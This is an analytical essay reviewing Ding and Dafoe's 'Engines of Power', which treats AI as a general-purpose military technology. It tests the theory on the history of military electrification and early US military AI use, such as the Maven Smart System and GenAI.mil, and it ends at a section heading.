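# Ding and Dafoe's "Engines of Power": AI as a general-purpose military transformation

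## What the paper argues and which views it opposes

In the article *Engines of power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe ask how technologies such as electricity and artificial intelligence (AI) alter the military balance between states. They argue that a technology with very many uses changes armed forces broadly, after a delay of decades, and partly by making the economy behind them more productive. They also argue that armed forces gain most when they have close links to a strong civilian industry in the technology. Ding and Dafoe test their argument on the electrification of warfare and then apply it to AI.

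Ding and Dafoe posted a first version of *Engines of Power* as a preprint in June 2021. Ding was then a doctoral student at Oxford with a fellowship at Stanford. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group where Ding also worked. The European Journal of International Security received a manuscript in February 2022, accepted a revised version that December, and published it online on 7 February 2023. By then Ding had become an assistant professor at George Washington University and Dafoe had moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

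The core argument is the same in both versions, though the preprint has more historical detail and fuller notes on definitions. In an important addition to the journal version, Ding and Dafoe write that a general-purpose technology will entrench the existing military ranking if the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian sectors to draw on. They thank an anonymous reviewer for help with that point.

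### What makes a technology general-purpose

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economists who study long-run growth, and they mostly agree on three criteria. First, the technology must keep improving, enough to sustain a research programme of its own. Second, it must be pervasive, which Ding and Dafoe break down into range (how many industries and people use it) and variety (how many different things they do with it). A screw has enormous range, because nearly every industry fastens things together, but hardly any variety, while a computer has both. Third, it must have strong complementarities, meaning that it yields its full benefits only when related technologies change with it.

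Factory electrification is an example of complementarity. Older factories each ran on a central steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved very little energy. The big productivity gains came only once each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools and a different factory layout. Economists use the term "complementary innovations" for the further inventions and reorganisations that a technology needs, and most of Ding and Dafoe's theory depends on them.

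Aircraft engines are not a general-purpose technology. They improve continually and work well in combination with other technologies, but they have few uses. Ding and Dafoe see a rough sign of the difference in ordinary language. People speak of the electrification or computerisation of armed forces, and Chinese writers use *zhinenghua*, "intelligentisation", for AI, but there is no such word for what aircraft engines did. Nuclear fission also has too few uses to qualify. Its military use was essentially nuclear weapons, though Ding and Dafoe leave out naval reactors. Dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, include every general-purpose technology but also many narrower ones, such as aircraft and fission.

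Ding and Dafoe admit in the preprint that the boundary between general-purpose technologies and others is fuzzy. Some scholars count aircraft as general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe reply that aircraft appeared on none of the published lists covered by a 2008 survey. This is decent evidence of how economists use the term, but it doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place.

### How such a technology changes military power

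Ding and Dafoe apply the economics to war by treating the branches and units of an armed force like industries, and military effectiveness, meaning how well armed forces turn resources into fighting power, like productivity. They call the military version of the process a general-purpose military transformation. They concede that the analogy is loose, because units inside an army nominally share a mission and get their money from one main source, so there is no real market, and because effectiveness is much harder to measure than economic output.

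"Engines of Power" starts from the claim that a computer's capacity to process large amounts of data has many military uses, including targeting, supply, codebreaking and managing a unit's budget. The effect on military effectiveness depends on all these uses together, so no single use shows the full effect.

The breadth of a general-purpose technology's uses makes them hard to foresee, because many depend on complementary innovations that nobody has yet made. People at first used the steam engine only to pump water out of flooded mines. In the late 1940s, a US Commerce Department survey estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the entire country's needs. Nuclear weapons were also unpredictable, but there people knew what the device was for and couldn't foresee how strategy would evolve around it, whereas with a general-purpose technology they don't even know what devices it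 will lead to.

In the theory, a general-purpose technology also strengthens armed forces indirectly, through industry. It raises productivity across the economy, and a more productive economy can equip its forces better. For the link from productivity to fighting power, Ding and Dafoe rely on the political scientist Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that economically more productive countries fought more effectively. Beckley's finding does not show where the productivity came from, so for that step they rely on economic historians who found waves of growth following steam, electricity and computing. Few inventions have an effect on this scale. The economic historian Robert Fogel concluded in a classic study that even the railways made no overwhelming contribution to the productive potential of the American economy.

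Ding and Dafoe expect an adoption lag (the time between a founding invention and its widespread use) of several decades, because armed forces must retrain people, reorganise units and wait for complementary innovations. Economists saw the same lag in the 1980s, when computers seemed to be everywhere but had not yet raised measured productivity. After the transistor was invented, makers of computers and hearing aids were using semiconductors within a decade, but the telecommunications industry took much longer, even though its needs had largely inspired their development. Fast progress in a technology is therefore weak evidence of fast adoption, and Ding and Dafoe think that writers on military AI regularly confuse the two.

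The apparent length of the delay depends partly on when one considers a transformation complete. Ding and Dafoe consider it complete once the technology has spread across a wide range of military applications. They credit modern precision weapons to the transistor, but one could trace the same weapons back to nineteenth-century electrical inventions and get a much longer delay.

The last claim, industrial dependency, concerns who benefits. A general-purpose technology has far more uses in civilian life than in war, so most of the money, engineers and follow-on inventions gather in the civilian economy, and civilian demand steers development. An armed force that wants the full benefit has to adapt to this, for instance by adopting commercial technical standards and coping with private employers who attract most of the talent. Buying some equipment is not enough, as in Ding and Dafoe's example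 of an army that has acquired a single dynamo but has not electrified.

Scholars of military innovation usually explain the adoption of a new weapon by how well it fits an armed force's culture, budget or organisation. Ding and Dafoe accept that these factors matter for each application of a general-purpose technology such as AI, but argue that a country's industrial base (its civilian firms, skilled workers and infrastructure in the technology) affects all the applications at once. The industrial base matters much less for a narrow technology. For example, a country can maintain a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

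Ding and Dafoe grant that armed forces have incubated some general-purpose technologies, such as the transistor, which the US Army Signal Corps helped develop. But they argue that such technologies can emerge without military funding, since steam and electricity began commercially, and that civilian development usually takes over after the early phase.

A harder objection is that rich countries may simply be better at adopting any technology. In the preprint, Ding and Dafoe take the stronger view that links to the specific industry matter even among developed states. Their historical comparison of Britain with Russia only partly supports this, because Russia was much less developed. They use submarines, a narrow technology, as a check on this problem.

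### Single weapons and military revolutions

Ding and Dafoe mainly criticize research that studies military change one weapon at a time. They cite a systematic review of sixty cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not mention electricity. They also searched the journal database JSTOR for "general purpose technology" and found 365 articles, of which 262 were in economics and 33 in political science and international relations combined. In their view, much writing on AI still treats it as a single weapon, comparable to the nuclear weapon or the aircraft carrier.

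This isn't true of everyone Ding and Dafoe argue with. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already called AI "an enabler, a general-purpose technology with a multitude of applications" in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), and thought it closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he rejected the question of what would make AI the next stealth bomber. He also described the same two routes to national power, one direct and one through economic returns that pay for military investment. Ding and Dafoe do dispute the expectation that such technologies narrow the gaps between armed forces. Horowitz raised this as one possibility, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner expected it.

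Ding and Dafoe's relation to the literature on "revolutions in military affairs" is less clear. That literature grew out of Soviet military writing. In the mid to late 1970s, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment noticed that Soviet officers seemed to believe warfare had entered a period of major change. The office issued its own assessment in July 1992, later republished as Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*.

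The best-known general account of military revolutions is Andrew Krepinevich's essay *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), which counts as many as ten since the fourteenth century. In such a revolution, armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of systems and combine them with new ways of operating and organising, often multiplying their combat potential tenfold or more. Technology alone is never enough. The transition can be slow, taking about fifteen years for nuclear weapons and missiles, and roughly half a century for the change from wooden sailing ships to dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships of the early twentieth century.

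The theory overlaps a lot with earlier work on military revolutions. Krepinevich already describes the reorganisation and at least some of the delay. He also observes that the underlying technologies often come from outside the armed forces, as when gun-founders borrowed the method for casting church bells. Ding and Dafoe concede that this work describes how commercial inventions can drive military revolutions, and that it matches the broad outline of their theory. They claim to add an explanation of how and when this happens, by singling out one class of technology and tracing its route to military power. They also stress changes in industry. Some writers on military revolutions discuss changes in production, but most of the revolutions they list, including the nuclear one, did not involve substantial industrial upgrading.

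Ding and Dafoe disagree with Krepinevich mainly about the industrial base. He argues that a much weaker economy "need not be an absolute barrier" to competing with a richer rival, because smaller powers can sometimes substitute ideas and organisation for resources. Japan built first-rate naval aviation between the world wars with a national product less than a fifth of America's, and the Soviet Union built a nuclear force to rival the American one while recovering from the German invasion. Neither country, however, could keep up indefinitely against a richer and equally determined rival.

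Ding and Dafoe could accept both examples, since carrier aviation and nuclear weapons are narrow technologies by their criteria, and industrial dependency should be weaker for such technologies. But Krepinevich also suggested that cheap information technology might lower the barriers for America's competitors. The two theories do conflict here, because computers are widely considered a general-purpose technology.

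### What the theory predicts for AI

Ding and Dafoe make three predictions. First, AI will matter more in communications, intelligence, decision support and logistics than in weapons, and will also have effects by making manufacturing more efficient. Second, these effects will take longer to arrive than the ten to twenty years that influential articles of the late 2010s expected, and could take until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. Third, AI could reinforce existing military balances, provided the leading armed forces have stronger connections to their civilian AI sectors than their challengers have.

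The condition in the last prediction matters. Under the theory, the advantage goes to whichever side has better links to a broad base of AI engineers and infrastructure, even if that side is the challenger. A large civilian AI industry would not help much if the armed forces could not draw on it.

The predictions are also in slight tension with the claim about poor foresight. Ding and Dafoe say that anyone who tries to settle AI's ultimate military effects in advance deserves deep scepticism, yet they rank weapons below logistics. The most charitable reading is that they are predicting the general pattern of change, in which AI has many scattered uses, and leaving the particular uses open. On that reading, the ranking is the part of the forecast that deserves the least confidence.

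Ding and Dafoe offer their analysis as an initial guide, much as studies of electrification once helped economists think about computers, and they are fairly explicit about its limits. Electricity is a single case, and AI differs from it in important ways, including autonomy, the capacity of some AI systems to act without human direction. Military competition and the international system have also changed since the late nineteenth century, so the lessons apply only to the extent that the two periods are alike.

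Ding and Dafoe do not develop the point about autonomy, which could be the most serious of these limits. Much of the delay in their theory comes from the time people need to learn new skills and rearrange their work. If AI systems can take over part of that work, electricity's timetable may be a poor guide to AI's.

Ding and Dafoe do not model how one state's build-up provokes another's, or when such a contest would start or stop, though readers sometimes take the article for a contribution to the debate about arms races. In the journal version, the phrase "AI arms race" appears only in the first footnote, as an example of the habit of treating AI as a narrow technology. The footnote cites "Beyond the AI Arms Race", a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Ding co-wrote. The preprint has the same footnote and one more passing mention, next to autonomous weapons, in a complaint that weapon systems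 get too much attention.

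## Electricity in warfare, from the 1870s to 1945

Ding and Dafoe chose electricity as their test case because economists agree that it is a general-purpose technology and writers often compare AI to electricity. Their account runs mainly from the mid-1800s to 1918, with some material from the Second World War. Much of the account comes from engineers' trade journals and the writings of Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices.

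### Many uses, few of them weapons

Late nineteenth-century writers expected electricity to produce spectacular weapons. One journal imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and another publication predicted destructive electric rays. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, thought that an electrical machine able to kill whole armies would bring peace. Such expectations lasted into the 1930s, when rumours of a German death ray led the British Air Ministry to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a ray unlikely and was working instead on detecting objects by radio, the principle behind radar.

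The actual uses were mostly less dramatic. French troops used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71 to reveal the Prussian army at night, and the telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly in the same war. In 1904 Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. During the First World War, the British used radio intelligence to track German submarines. British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

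Electricity also changed naval gunnery. On older battleships, each gun operated independently. On the dreadnoughts, a central station used electrical instruments to calculate the range for all the heavy guns, and one trigger fired them together, a system called director firing. This made long-range fire effective.

The evidence that electricity had a wide range of military uses is convincing, but it is less informative about how much those uses mattered in total. The naval historian Arthur Hezlet, on whom Ding and Dafoe rely heavily, put the electric firing of guns among electricity's "minor uses" in warships. In the preprint, Ding and Dafoe reply that the effect comes from many such improvements accumulating. That's reasonable, but they don't try to add them up.

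The evidence that people foresaw electricity's military uses poorly is more mixed than the predictions of death rays suggest. In 1886 Fiske predicted that every warship and fort would soon have a complete electrical system, with dynamos powering lamps, searchlights and motors, and he was roughly right. Yet in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe collected striking predictions, so their sample can't show how accurate a typical forecast was.

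### Electricity and war production

Electricity's indirect effect on military power came through factories. Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could standardise the flow of work and expand their plants, which made mass production easier. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the United States, many leading electrical manufacturers estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of their plants were supporting government needs. The War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres so that arms factories would have enough. In the Second World War, American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

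None of these figures isolates electricity's contribution. Wartime orders and money would have raised aircraft production anyway, and the 46 per cent rise in American energy use that Ding and Dafoe cite for 1939–44 includes fuels as well as electricity. The history of Allied bombing is better evidence. Planners at first ranked German electricity among their top targets but later lowered its priority. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that systematic attacks on the power system would have crippled German war industry.

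Researchers disagree about whether electricity raised productivity everywhere. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use and output per worker in the factories of five countries before the Second World War. The United States had a clear productivity gain in the 1920s. Britain, France, Germany and Japan electrified along similar paths, but their productivity growth differed. It sped up in Britain and, less clearly, in Japan across the whole interwar period. In France it sped up in the 1920s and then stalled, and in Germany it did not speed up.

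Ristuccia and Solomou also looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity had a correlation of only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. This is weaker evidence than the international comparison, because it covers only five years, during a depression. Electricity consumption also doesn't show whether a factory had reorganised to use electricity well, which is what matters according to the theory.

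In the preprint, Ding and Dafoe respond by citing Petralia's *GPTs and growth* (2021), where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, as evidence of a general productivity boost. Petralia studied the adoption of electrical and electronic technologies in American counties in the 1920s. But Ristuccia and Solomou already accept that the United States had such a boost, and American evidence can't settle what happened in France or Germany. The journal version omits the dispute and calls the surge in "the US and other advanced economies" well documented.

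### How long adoption took

American factories are economists' standard example of a long adoption lag. Ding and Dafoe write that electrification there did not take off until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. That date fits the productivity gains better than the spread of electric motors. According to the preprint's figures, motors rose from under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 to 55 per cent by 1919.

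Ding and Dafoe trace two military innovations, radio and the electric firing of guns, each in one early and one late adopter. The table gives the dates for each and the lag, calculated from the starting invention to widespread adoption.

| Use | Starting invention | First equipment | First use in war | Widespread adoption | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | Radio waves, 1888 | British fleet, 1900 | 1904–05 | "Patchy global network" of the Royal Navy, 1914 | 26 years |
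| Radio in air forces | Radio waves, 1888 | 1916–18 | First World War | Full radio sets in the German air force, 1938 | 50 years |
| Electric firing in navies | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | British navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 | 28 years |
| Electric firing in armies | Alternating-current motor, 1886 | Miniguns, 1950s | Vietnam War | 10,000 American miniguns, 1960s | About 80 years |

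The two rows on gun firing have serious problems. The British navy was firing guns electrically more than a decade before the invention that supposedly made this possible. It could do so because a simple firing circuit only has to ignite the charge and needs no motor, whereas a minigun uses a motor to spin a cluster of barrels. The two devices have little in common, so the 80-year lag means very little. Even the adoption figure for 1914 is uncertain, because Ding and Dafoe's *Supplementary Appendix* cites the same book by Hezlet for director firing on half the British fleet and on one-third of British dreadnoughts.

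The 50-year figure for radio in air forces is also misleading. Aeroplanes did not exist until 1903, and the peace settlement of 1919 barred Germany from having an air force, which it did not openly re-establish until 1935. Much of the delay therefore had nothing to do with how quickly airmen could learn to use radio.

Ding and Dafoe contrast a 26-year lag for naval radio with a short lag for submarines, but the two lags are about equal when counted from the same stage of development. Their radio count starts from a laboratory demonstration, while their submarine count starts from a working vessel. The US Navy acquired the *Holland*, which historians generally consider the first modern submarine, in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913, 13 years later. If the radio count also starts from working equipment, the British fleet's radio sets of 1900, the lag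 is 14 years. If the submarine count starts instead from the first electrically propelled boats of the mid-1880s, the lag is about 27 years.

The telegraph makes the starting point even harder to choose. Ding and Dafoe themselves say it was widely used in the American Civil War of 1861–65, before the first practical dynamos. They could argue that the telegraph ran on batteries and belongs to an earlier phase, but then Prussia's telegraphs of 1870 shouldn't count as evidence of how widely the later electrical inventions spread through armed forces.

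The more modest claim that the full transformation was slow does hold up, even though some major military uses of electricity came within about 15 years of the invention behind them. New uses kept arriving for decades after the first important ones. Radar became important only in the 1940s, half a century after the discovery of the radio reflections on which it depends. Britain founded a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers for its army in 1942, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members. By 1960, electrical installations made up 30 per cent of the cost of a British warship.

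Organisational resistance caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Until then, captains and fleet commanders had been largely independent at sea, and senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority because it would let officials on land give them orders. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Wilson to bring about the change. Ding and Dafoe compare the Navy's resistance to factory owners' reluctance to rearrange their plants. It also fits the older explanations of military innovation that they want to supplement, because officers may resist any technology that weakens their authority, even one with few uses.

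### Dependence on civilian industry

The US armed forces struggled to keep electricians. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Fiske complained that most of the navy's trained electricians had left for colleges and private companies.

Civilian industry also set technical standards. Before 1898, the American military preferred direct current for all its projects, although civilian utilities were moving to alternating current. Maintaining separate power systems for coastal forts became expensive, and the army eventually adopted the civilian standard. This is good evidence that civilian demand shaped the technology's development.

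Ding and Dafoe searched the records of the Middlesex tribunal in England, which heard more than 8,000 appeals against conscription between 1916 and 1918. They found "electrical" in the occupation field of 58 cases, "chemical" in eight, "steel" in seven and "submarine" in none. They take this as a sign that the war effort depended unusually heavily on civilian electrical workers.

The counts are weak evidence. Ding and Dafoe don't say how many people in Middlesex worked in each field, so the higher number may only mean that there were more electrical workers. The county bordered London and was not a centre of steelmaking or submarine construction. Exemption rules also affected who needed to appeal. A dispute at the Weymouth tribunal is more informative. An electrical company tried to keep its engineers, and the military representative answered that the forces urgently needed electricians too.

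This evidence shows that armed forces competed with industry for skilled people and had to follow civilian standards, but not yet that the country with the stronger industry gets the better electrified forces. A booming civilian sector trains more electricians but also makes them more expensive to hire.

A comparison between Britain and the United States, which Ding and Dafoe don't make, raises a problem for their argument. Ristuccia and Solomou found that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for much of the period from 1902 to 1938. Yet the Royal Navy had equipped its fleet with radio by 1900, while the US Navy, despite its country's stronger electrical economy, didn't integrate radio until about 1914. Ding and Dafoe could answer that Britain had the better base in radio because it was home to Marconi's wireless company. But that answer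 would make a narrow industry decisive, even though their theory stresses a broad industrial base.

Lo and Sutthiphisal's research supports a different version of industrial dependency. They studied how inventors outside the electrical industry used electrical technology in the late nineteenth-century United States. Knowledge spillovers between industries had little influence on where or how quickly the resulting inventions appeared. People's education and skills mattered more. If armed forces resembled those industries, a good supply of trained people would have helped them more than closeness to electrical companies.

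### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe's main test of industrial dependency compares Britain with Russia. Britain had effective wireless communications and electrical fire control in the First World War. Russia had neither the equipment nor enough people who could use it. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it imported essential components such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian firms could not replace them.

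The Russian armed forces tried hard to electrify, training scientists, subsidising domestic firms and testing new equipment. Their electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian Mine School. But success with mines didn't spread to the rest of the forces, which is what industrial dependency predicts.

Ding and Dafoe illustrate the consequences in battle with Tannenberg, where Germany destroyed a Russian army in August 1914 and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. Because the Russians could not encrypt their messages properly, the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. Ding and Dafoe quote a former US Army signals officer and a military historian who attribute the defeat largely to "an almost total lack of signal communication".

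Historians of the battle usually give other causes as well. Russia attacked before it had finished mobilising, to relieve France, and its supply services could not keep up with the troops. The two Russian armies advanced on either side of the Masurian Lakes, too far apart to help each other, and the northern one was slow to pursue the Germans, who were therefore able to concentrate against the southern army, partly by rail. Poor signals made coordination harder and probably contributed a good deal to the defeat, but we can't tell from Tannenberg how much of Russia's weakness came from its electrical industry.

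Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia, as the poorer country, was worse than Britain at adopting any new technology. Submarines appeared in the same period and changed naval warfare, but had few uses. If Russia kept up with Britain in submarines while falling behind in electricity, general backwardness would be a less likely explanation.

Ding and Dafoe say that Russia was "closer to parity" in submarines. They give the Russian navy 18 before the war in the article but 16 in the appendix, citing the same dataset, against 77 for Britain. On either count, Britain had between four and five times as many. They make a better case on quality, since Russia launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912 and ranked some of its boats with the best foreign designs. Russian submarines also sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea. In the Baltic, Russia's Bars-class boats sank eight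 merchant ships in 1916–17 and British submarines sank 15 in total, but those figures cover only one sea and can't be used to compare the two fleets. There is no common measure of the gaps in submarines and in electrification, so nobody can say which was larger.

Submarines are also a poor control because they ran on electric motors and batteries when submerged. Ding and Dafoe call them an application of electricity in a note to the preprint, and add that the war exposed Russia's dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines. If that dependence held Russian submarines back, it supports the argument about industrial dependency, but then submarines can't serve as the comparison case that didn't need an electrical industry. If Russia built good submarines anyway, its weak electrical industry mattered less than the theory implies.

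The comparison is also uneven because it sets one kind of vessel against everything that electricity does for an armed force. A fairer match for submarines would be a single electrical application such as mines, and Russia did well with those too. So the evidence shows that a country with a weak industrial base can excel in isolated areas. This fits Ding and Dafoe's theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that poor countries can afford to be good at only a few things.

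### Is the category useful?

Some economic historians doubt that general-purpose technologies are a useful category. One is Alexander Field, whose 2008 survey Ding and Dafoe use to exclude aircraft from the category. Ristuccia and Solomou report that only steam, electricity and information technology appear on all eleven lists Field surveyed. Field argues that the selection criteria are subjective and leave out narrower inventions with large effects on growth. Steam's place in the category is also doubtful, because in 1870, more than 150 years after the first practical engine, coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing still accounted for two-thirds of steam power.

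Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that a technology's economic effect depends on how deeply it changes each industry and how quickly it is adopted, as well as on its breadth. A narrow technology can therefore have a large effect. The same is plausible in war. Submarines had essentially one important use, yet they became a severe threat to shipping in the First World War. No major navy had foreseen that attacking merchant ships would become their main role, so narrow technologies can be hard to predict too.

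Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend the concept in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics, without specifying their effects on the wider economy. They point out that only the early models predicted an inevitable slowdown followed by a surge in growth, so the absence of a surge doesn't refute the concept. They aren't much concerned about borderline cases either, because economists also speak of capital-intensive industries without having a sharp boundary. The term remains in use. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, for example, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) look for wide adoption and many follow-on innovations when they consider AI's effect on productivity.

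This defence supports the concept more than Ding and Dafoe's use of it. If a technology can be general-purpose without producing a surge in productivity, its indirect effect on military power has to be proved separately in each case. Bekar and colleagues also prefer a definition that includes technologies with a single broad function that most of the economy uses, and they give the aeroplane as an example. Ding and Dafoe need a stricter definition because they treat aircraft as a narrow technology.

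## AI in the US armed forces

The US armed forces offer an early test of Ding and Dafoe's predictions about AI, because they have used it heavily in a war and officials have released figures on its use. But most of these figures come from the people who run the programmes, and most are counts of users and targets, which don't measure military effectiveness.

### Where the 2050s estimate comes from

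Ding and Dafoe start from the early 2010s, when researchers made breakthroughs in deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind most current AI. They add the roughly forty years that American factories took to electrify and arrive at the 2050s. Other lags from the history of electricity give quite different dates, as the table shows.

| Source of the lag | Length | Date for AI, counting from 2012 |
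|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 26 years | 2038 |
| Electrification of American factories | About 40 years | About 2052 |
| Radio in air forces | 50 years | 2062 |
| Military electrification as a whole, from the transformer (1886) to the Second World War | About 55 years | About 2067 |

The last row uses Ding and Dafoe's own test of when a transformation is complete. In a note, they judge that electricity passed this test in the Second World War. That implies a later date than the one they give, because they base their forty years on factories rather than armed forces. Each of the two radio rows tracks one use in one country's forces, so 2038 would be the date for one application of AI.

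In another note, Ding and Dafoe mention "some evidence" that the wait for a productivity boost from a new general-purpose technology has shortened over time. This would point to an earlier date, but they don't adjust their estimate for it. The 2050s are best taken as an illustration of how long such a change can last.

Important early uses of AI wouldn't refute the estimate either. Navies first used radio in war 16 years after the discovery of radio waves, and the United States used AI on a large scale against Iran 14 years after 2012.

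### What American forces use AI for

The best-documented use is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. The software combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, picks out possible targets and helps staff plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had been recording far more video than analysts could watch.

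Maven had its largest test in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Maven with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days. Classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent from one month to the next during the campaign, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*).

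AI has also spread into office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial chatbots. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that staff had used it to deploy over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Some search federal law, and others answer questions about the law of armed conflict. Given his position, Stanley's testimony is partly a case for his own budget.

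Logistics is further behind. The Pentagon is extending Maven to supply chains, unit readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and Indo-Pacific Command is developing an AI tool for supply decisions. But Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Stanley said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses and not good at connecting its supply and logistics data.

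CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined two processes that AI could speed up: resupplying army units with ammunition and planning each day's air missions, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. In both cases the main obstacle was getting the data, which was harder than writing the software because much of the data sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. This fits the claim that a general-purpose technology needs complementary innovations, since somebody has to reorganise the records before AI can use them.

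### Is targeting software part of a weapon?

Ding and Dafoe rank weapons below decision support and logistics, so Maven's place in their ranking depends on whether it counts as a weapon or as decision support. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls it a decision-support program but reports that it helped choose the weapons as well as the targets. Maven sorts information and makes suggestions, and Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said humans will always make the final decision to shoot. However, its main output in Iran was a list of things to bomb.

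Ding and Dafoe count director firing on the dreadnoughts as one of electricity's many scattered uses rather than as a new weapon, even though it served only to aim and fire guns. They expect AI to interact with weapons in a similar way. By that standard, Maven supports their prediction, at least against the view that AI would matter mainly through autonomous weapons.

This standard makes the prediction very hard to refute, because almost any AI outside the missile would count in its favour. A stricter test would compare targeting with uses that have no direct connection to a strike, such as logistics. By that test, the early evidence goes against Ding and Dafoe's ranking, since targeting is well ahead of logistics.

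One of the few measured gains also comes from AI inside a weapon. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) cites an estimate from Ukraine that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though their precision remains low. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. If American forces bought such drones in large numbers, AI could have a substantial effect through weapons.

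### Access, use and fighting power

*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million workers had used GenAI.mil by September 2026, nine months after the portal opened. About 500,000 people, a sixth of the workforce, were using generative AI nearly every day. This adoption was very fast compared with that of electricity.

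The growth is probably real, but the reported figures are too inconsistent to establish a precise trend. A day after that report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than the total number of people said to have ever used the portal. The figures for Maven are also inconsistent. In May, Stanley reported a fourfold increase to over 50,000 users, but in September another official said that there had already been about 50,000 in January and that there were now over 100,000.

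Heavy use of Maven doesn't show that US forces fight better with it. When Breaking Defense asked what that use was producing, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. The evidence on targeting is stronger. CSET describes how an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Steckler reports an intelligence official's estimate that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before image recognition, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added.

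But 13,000 targets in 38 days is only about 340 a day. Once staff can process thousands a day, the supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting probably limits a campaign, and faster software adds little. Defense One reports that the war also showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to match its operations to the munitions it would have over the next 90 days.

Steckler argues that the faster strikes brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights, and compares them to the counts of bombs and sorties in Vietnam. These tests are too strict for judging military effectiveness, because replacing 2,000 staff with 20 would improve it even in a war that failed politically.

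Accuracy is a more serious concern. On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible, and Breaking Defense wrote that outdated intelligence was reportedly the cause. Software that processes targets faster doesn't correct that kind of error and could repeat it in more strikes.

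### Defence production

The theory also predicts that AI will strengthen armed forces by making manufacturing more efficient. Steckler's figures for American industry don't suggest a large boost yet. Manufacturing output was still below its 2022 level in 2026, and factories were using a smaller share of their capacity than the long-run average. These totals cover the whole sector, so they don't rule out gains in particular arms plants, and output could have been even lower without AI.

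Drone production has had mixed results. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The LUCAS attack drone went from contract to combat in less than a year. But Steckler attributes that success to a small, specialised manufacturer, which had copied an Iranian design, so LUCAS isn't evidence that AI sped up production.

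AI may hold back some defence production in the short run. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders were competing for engines with AI data centres, which use the same engines in their generators. The United States had a comparable problem with electricity in the First World War.

### Why adoption takes time

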